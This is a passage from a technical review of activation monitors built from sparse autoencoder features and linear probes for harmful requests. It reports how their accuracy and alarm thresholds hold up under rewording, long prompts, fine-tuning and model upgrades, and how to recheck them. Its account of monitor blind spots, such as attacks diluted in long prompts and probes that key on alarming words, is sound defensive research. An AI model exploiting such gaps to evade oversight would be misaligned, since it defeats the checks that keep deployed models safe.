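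Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the argument on artificial activations built from 50 to 10,000 known concepts, keeping some combinations of concepts out of the training data. When they supplied the true concept directions and searched for the best combination of directions separately for each activation, a classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, the same search using directions learned by a traditional method reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the traditional method also learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any number of concepts.

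The team then kept the SAE's directions but replaced its one-step encoder with the slower search. This made little difference because the main problem was that many of the SAE's learned directions were wrong, which a better encoder would not have fixed.

This evidence comes from artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, the team could test only ordinary text classification, where the traditional method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. According to the team, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The "living room" feature may be a natural example of the problem, since it seems to represent both the concept and the English language.

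### Images and medical search

Results from outside language models look more favourable to SAEs. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the outputs of three image models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted one linear classifier to the SAE features and another to the original outputs, then tested both on images of the same objects in other styles. Each cell gives the accuracy with the original outputs, followed by the accuracy with SAE features:

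| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0%, 75.5% | 70.2%, 72.5% | 68.6%, 66.4% |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2%, 63.4% | 53.5%, 53.8% | 28.8%, 25.4% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2%, 61.8% | 42.1%, 39.6% | 5.0%, 2.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2%, 66.3% | 57.5%, 55.8% | 27.3%, 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. The table supports this for DINOv2 on three of the four collections, but accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sculptures fell by almost 9 points, which outweighs the gains. Across the three models, SAE features helped in five comparisons and hurt in seven. They suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its outputs were too specialised. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original outputs.

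In medical search, sparse features transferred more consistently. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search engine uses to match queries to documents. They trained SAEs on one medical collection and added a loss that pulls each query towards its relevant documents. They compared these SAEs with versions trained the same way but without a strict limit on active features.

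On the training collection, the versions without the limit gave the best search results. On the three collections least like it, which consist of questions from online forums and the web pages cited in the answers, the sparse versions did about as well or slightly better. Bouchacourt and Brison think the limit stops an SAE from fitting the training collection too closely. The features' descriptions, written from the training collection, also remained useful on the new collections.

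Both studies use many features together, so other features can compensate when one fails. The answerability study mostly tested single features, which is a harder test, though adding more features didn't help. The medical SAEs also learned from human judgements of relevance, which ordinary SAE training doesn't use. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a feature such as "legal citation" would keep its meaning in another domain.

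### Rewording and reformatting a prompt

Features can shift even when the request stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed 1,000 prompts in one of two ways. They altered the text around the request, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper, or they edited small details such as punctuation and single words. They compared feature values at the same point in the original request. In all 27 SAEs they tested, from eight language models, changes to the surrounding text shifted features more than small edits did.

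The shifts were often predictable. Mei and Ma selected features that had repeatedly moved in one direction, then tested them on new versions of the same kinds of change. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly affected ones.

To see whether the shifts mattered, Mei and Ma trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from the SAE features of two models, then kept the probes fixed. The AUC stayed above 0.90 after every kind of change, yet between 4.2% and 9.5% of the probes' decisions flipped. Both can happen because the AUC depends only on how the prompts rank. If a wrapper raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but prompts that were just below the decision threshold move above it.

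Resetting about 20 features per prompt to their values on the original prompt reversed about 72% of the errors on altered prompts. This can help diagnose errors but not prevent them, because in ordinary use there is no original prompt to compare with.

### Using features to detect unfamiliar inputs

The way features respond to an input can warn that the input is unusual. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, then tested it on text with typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on the clean text. The researchers used ReLU SAEs because a TopK SAE uses a fixed number of features for any text.

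They combined this signal with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. A feature that fires on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its value to the score, while one that fires on half the examples adds nothing. The score therefore rises when the SAE reconstructs an input badly or uses rare features to reconstruct it.

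Suresh and colleagues report that the score is stable when they retrain the SAE with a new seed. This is plausible because the score doesn't depend on any particular feature reappearing. But the score only roughly separates familiar from unfamiliar text. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569. With typos in a fifth, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the score would miss many altered passages.

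In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) detect out-of-distribution images by which features fire and how strongly, not by how many fire. They trained SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and recorded the average feature values for each class of object. If the classifier labels a new image "whale", their method compares the image's features with the whale average and flags the image if the cosine similarity is too low.

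The average AUC across eight collections of unfamiliar images was 0.92 for one classifier and 0.90 for another, compared with 0.89 for the best existing method on each. Using several layers worked better than using only the last, because blur, noise and unusual textures often showed up more clearly in earlier layers.

The averages hide large differences between collections. The AUC was 0.986 and 0.998 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs the classifiers were trained on, but only 0.73 and 0.64 for new kinds of object that closely resemble familiar ones. If text behaves in the same way, such a detector would easily flag a list of machine part numbers given to a dictionary trained on American judgments. It would be much more likely to miss a Canadian judgment, whose citations closely resemble American ones, even though a "legal citation" feature might fail to activate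 on some of them.

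## Does a monitor built on fixed features keep working?

A monitor built on fixed features gives the same results while the model, the dictionary and the inputs stay the same. When a developer replaces the model with a successor, a linear probe for harmful requests often ranks prompts about as well as before, although some kinds of fine-tuning damage it. The probe's alarm threshold is less reliable. In one test, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15% while the AUC hardly changed. Thresholds can also fail when only the inputs change. A threshold is easy to reset, but someone has to notice the problem first.

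### Retraining the dictionary

A monitor that nobody changes applies the same stored weights to the same model, so a given text always gets the same score. This is true even if another training run would have found different features, so the seed experiments have no bearing on such a monitor.

The seed matters if a team retrains the dictionary and expects to find its old features in the new one. If a monitor reads ten features and each reappears independently with probability $p$, the chance that all ten reappear is $p^{10}$. With $p = 0.75$, the average that Gerasimov and colleagues measured in GPT-2, this chance is 6%, although seven or eight of the ten would typically reappear. With $p = 0.95$, their cut-off for a stable feature, it is 60%.

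If even one of the ten is unstable, the chance of recovering the whole list is at most 5%. It is also doubtful that the features reappear independently. If some training runs go better than others, features will tend to reappear or go missing together, which makes it more likely that all ten return.

The team can avoid the problem by keeping the old dictionary for the monitor and using the new one for research. With a ReLU SAE, it needs to keep only the encoder weights and offsets for the ten features, but with a TopK SAE it needs the whole encoder, because whether one feature fires depends on the values of the others.

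### Moving a probe to a successor model

Developers can't avoid replacing the model as easily. Tsatsos tested how replacing it affects a probe that detects harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, using harmful and harmless prompts from the public XSTest collection, with alarming words in both groups. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to a distilled model and a chat model made from the same base, testing it on kinds of prompt left out of its training.

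| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled model: change in AUC | Distilled model: rotation | Chat model: change in AUC | Chat model: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

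A model's safety direction points from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the two models, but the probes performed almost as well as before.

The result held on prompts from OR-Bench, another public collection, where the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The probes were weaker there on the base models, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, so some of those scores had less room to fall.

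Small losses are still possible. The uncertainty range for one distilled model reaches down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the ranges are too narrow. All the distilled models came from one developer's recipe. The chat models received plain text, but a monitor in a real product would have to handle their usual chat format.

### How a probe survives a 30-degree rotation

Tsatsos compared the results with a simple prediction, which assumes that the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds of points in activation space, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the successor's safety direction would then keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that separation, or 87% at 30 degrees.

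Losing 13% of the separation costs little AUC. The two are related by

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. If a new probe trained on the successor had an AUC of 0.93, then $d$ would be 2.09. The old probe would keep a separation of 1.81, for an AUC of 0.90.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. The uncertainty on each figure is at least 11 percentage points, and probes on the chat models did not consistently beat the predictions, so the better result on the distilled models is only suggestive.

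In an invented example, the average unsafe prompt in the base model lies at (1, 0) relative to the average safe one, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. In the successor, the difference is (1, 0.58), a rotation of 30 degrees. The first coordinate hasn't changed, so if prompts vary along it as much as before, the old probe separates safe and unsafe prompts as well as it did in the base model.

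A new probe could also use the second number. If prompts vary equally in both directions, the old probe has 87% of the new probe's separation, as the formula predicts. This rises to 96% if prompts vary twice as much in the second direction, because that direction is then less useful.

The size of the angle therefore poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

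### Fine-tuning that damages probes

Results from other kinds of update are less reassuring. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them to altered copies of the same models. Some copies were quantised, meaning each weight was stored with fewer bits. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

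| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How often probes got worse also depended on what they detected. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of those for telling unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may have disturbed the activations that the personal-data probes use.

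Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between Duan's results and those of Tsatsos. Duan counted probes at six fixed layers and read the activation at a single token. Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated the training prompts and averaged over eight tokens. But even with XSTest probes, an operator can't infer from one successful transfer that the next will succeed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard XSTest probes lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUC when Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

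The updated models usually still contained the information. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of these models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair also worked, and it needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and updated models, learned a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe.

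This realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its loss or rose above 0.70. But the probes for personal data returned to about their original AUC of 0.855, scoring between 0.853 and 0.861.

### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version and kept the probe and threshold. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

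These five show the range:

| Update | AUC before and after | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 0.917, 0.911 | 17 times | 40%, then 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 0.920, 0.921 | 6.8 times | 41%, then 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 0.909, 0.913 | 1.6 times | 37%, then 43% |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74%, then 37% |
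| Tulu 3 8B, final training stage | 0.987, 0.987 | 0.9 times | 83%, then 81% |

The first row is the case where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives 17 times rather than 15 because it averages the ratio over many random splits of the prompts. In a service with a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 150,000 a day. The failure in the fourth row is more dangerous, because the monitor raised fewer alarms while missing far more harmful prompts.

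As with reformatted prompts, the cause can be an equal shift in every score, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones.

If an update adds 1 to every score, the threshold flags 9% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If the update subtracts 1, the threshold flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and 9% of harmful ones. The higher detection rate for Mistral's chat model therefore doesn't mean the probe improved. Most of the gain would disappear if the operator raised the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%.

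In 57 of Shire and Kim's 63 comparisons, a shift and a stretch of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. They accounted for a smaller share, 17 of 22, of the comparisons in which the rate had clearly changed. ComBat removes the same kinds of shift and stretch from radiomic features.

Moving from a base model to a chat model seemed to disturb thresholds more than later updates did, but Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between those two sets of tests, which may have caused the difference. They describe an anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B that found the same pattern.

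Setting a new threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first set, with no new labels. With one standard way of fitting the map, realignment alone left the rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case. A team that realigns the activations should therefore still reset the threshold.

### The same threshold on new inputs

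A threshold can fail on new data even if the model never changes. Tsatsos set a threshold on probe scores to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it to the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes gave these prompts lower scores, so the threshold caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of them with the four base models.

At the probes' default threshold, false alarms were the larger problem. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. On the base models, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test whose only harmless examples were ordinary instructions would have missed the problem.

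Thresholds still need rechecking when a monitor has more training data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent classifier on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless conversations in their validation data. It flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in their test data, 5.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity, and 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions. It caught 93% of harmful passages in the test conversations and 79% of harmful requests from an outside collection.

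Long inputs caused larger failures in Kramár and colleagues' tests on Gemini. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attack prompts, but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, probably because averaging diluted the few harmful tokens. The probe flagged only 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so its false-alarm rate did not reveal the failure. A probe that takes the highest score instead of an average can raise too many false alarms, and one such design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

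Training on long prompts solved most of this but took 22 times the resources. Better designs trained only on short prompts did almost as well. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds. Choosing the best seed on validation data reduced the weighted error rate by 0.008 on average, while the best design had an error rate 0.039 lower than the linear probe's.

### Do probes detect harm or alarming words?

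A probe may also fail on new inputs because it never learned the intended concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections.

A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. That alone doesn't show the probes were counting words, because very different methods can both do well on an easy test. Two further experiments provide better evidence.

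In the first experiment, a language model replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. When the language model then reworded the same harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless, so they had evidently learned to detect how the requests were phrased. In the second experiment, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful, which suggests that they also relied on alarming words.

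These probes could do well in training by relying largely on wording, because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles. Wording is less useful on XSTest, where the probes that Tsatsos trained beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On OR-Bench, their advantage ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.20 for the largest model. How much a probe improves on a text-only classifier therefore depends on the probe and the test.

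### SAE features and ordinary probes

A classifier that can use only a few SAE features, each standing for one concept, might be less likely to learn such shortcuts from incidental wording. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent, then tested them on prompts from other collections, including disguised harmful prompts and harmless requests that quote harmful text.

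An ordinary probe on the raw activations reached an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the other collections. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction, which discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The missing information may have been spread over directions that the dictionary didn't contain, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

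The SAE also exposed an accidental cue in the training data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues removed this and other such cues before the comparison, so the SAE helped the ordinary probe too. Removing the cues probably explains some of the difference between their near-perfect result and the failures that Wang, Wei and colleagues found, but the tests also differed in difficulty.

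An ordinary probe is therefore the better default for a monitor with a known target and labelled examples. A probe also doesn't depend on a dictionary, so nobody has to find the monitor's old features in a new dictionary. SAE features are more useful for searching transcripts for unlabelled problems and for finding out what a probe might have learned from its training data.

### What to check after a change

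Companies have published more about new inputs than about new model versions. Alfano and colleagues built their classifier for a single model and say that whether it transfers to other deployed systems is an open question. Shire and Kim state that their study assumes a probe is reused after an update, and they make no claim about what any company does.

Their results and Duan's suggest that a team should recheck a monitor whenever it trains the model further. Quantisation seems to need only a brief check. A new product, language or prompt format also calls for a recheck, even if the model is unchanged. Each of these checks can reveal a different problem:

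| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare when features fire in the old and new models | a fixed set of unlabelled texts | the update changed what the features respond to |
| Count false alarms at the current threshold | stored harmless prompts | the threshold needs resetting |
| Measure detection after any reset | fresh labelled prompts | the monitor no longer separates harmful from harmless |
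| Run a text-only classifier on the same prompts | the same labelled prompts | the monitor adds little to the wording |

The first check should cover which texts make a feature fire as well as how often it fires. The "legal citation" feature could fire on 2% of tokens in both models but fire on disclaimers in the new one. This drift is a particular risk when a team moves a list of features from a base model to a chat model, because Galichin and colleagues found little overlap between the two models' features that respond most to harmful requests. The team should choose the features again on the chat model.

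Firing rates can also help show whether the inputs or the model changed. If alarms rise on live traffic but not on the fixed texts, the inputs have probably changed, and if they rise on both, the model has probably changed. A text-only classifier also helps, because its scores for a given prompt can't change when the model is updated.

Counting false alarms takes many prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the expected number of flags is 10, and chance alone will often move it by 3 in either direction. With 5,000 prompts, it is 50, give or take 7. Shire and Kim get more from a small set by using every score instead of only the few above the threshold. They estimate how much the false-alarm rate has changed from the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the harmless scores before and after the update:

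$$\frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_{\text{old}})/\sigma_{\text{old}}\big)}$$

Here $T$ is the threshold. In the earlier example, where an update added 1 to every score, the ratio is about 9. A ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 triggers an alert. In their first set of updates, this rule caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and raised no alert in 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%.

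The stored prompts have to resemble real use. The anonymous study that Shire and Kim describe found that resetting a threshold on harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate only when those prompts came from the same population as the validation prompts. The stored prompts should therefore include long prompts, the product's own chat format, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but can't restore lost detection, so the team also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure detection. A good test takes its harmful and harmless examples from the same source and includes some that weren't used in training. If the monitor detects 80% of 200 harmful prompts, its true detection rate could easily be 5 percentage points higher or lower. That is precise enough to reveal a failure like the one in Mistral's chat model.

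A team with many monitors can first recheck those most likely to have failed. Duan trained a model to predict how much an update would damage a probe, using facts available before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, ranking them by predicted damage found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

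If detection is still too low after realignment and a reset, the team should train a new probe. A new probe may be worth training even when the old one works. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe's AUC was 0.926, higher than on the base model, but a probe trained on the chat model reached 0.951.
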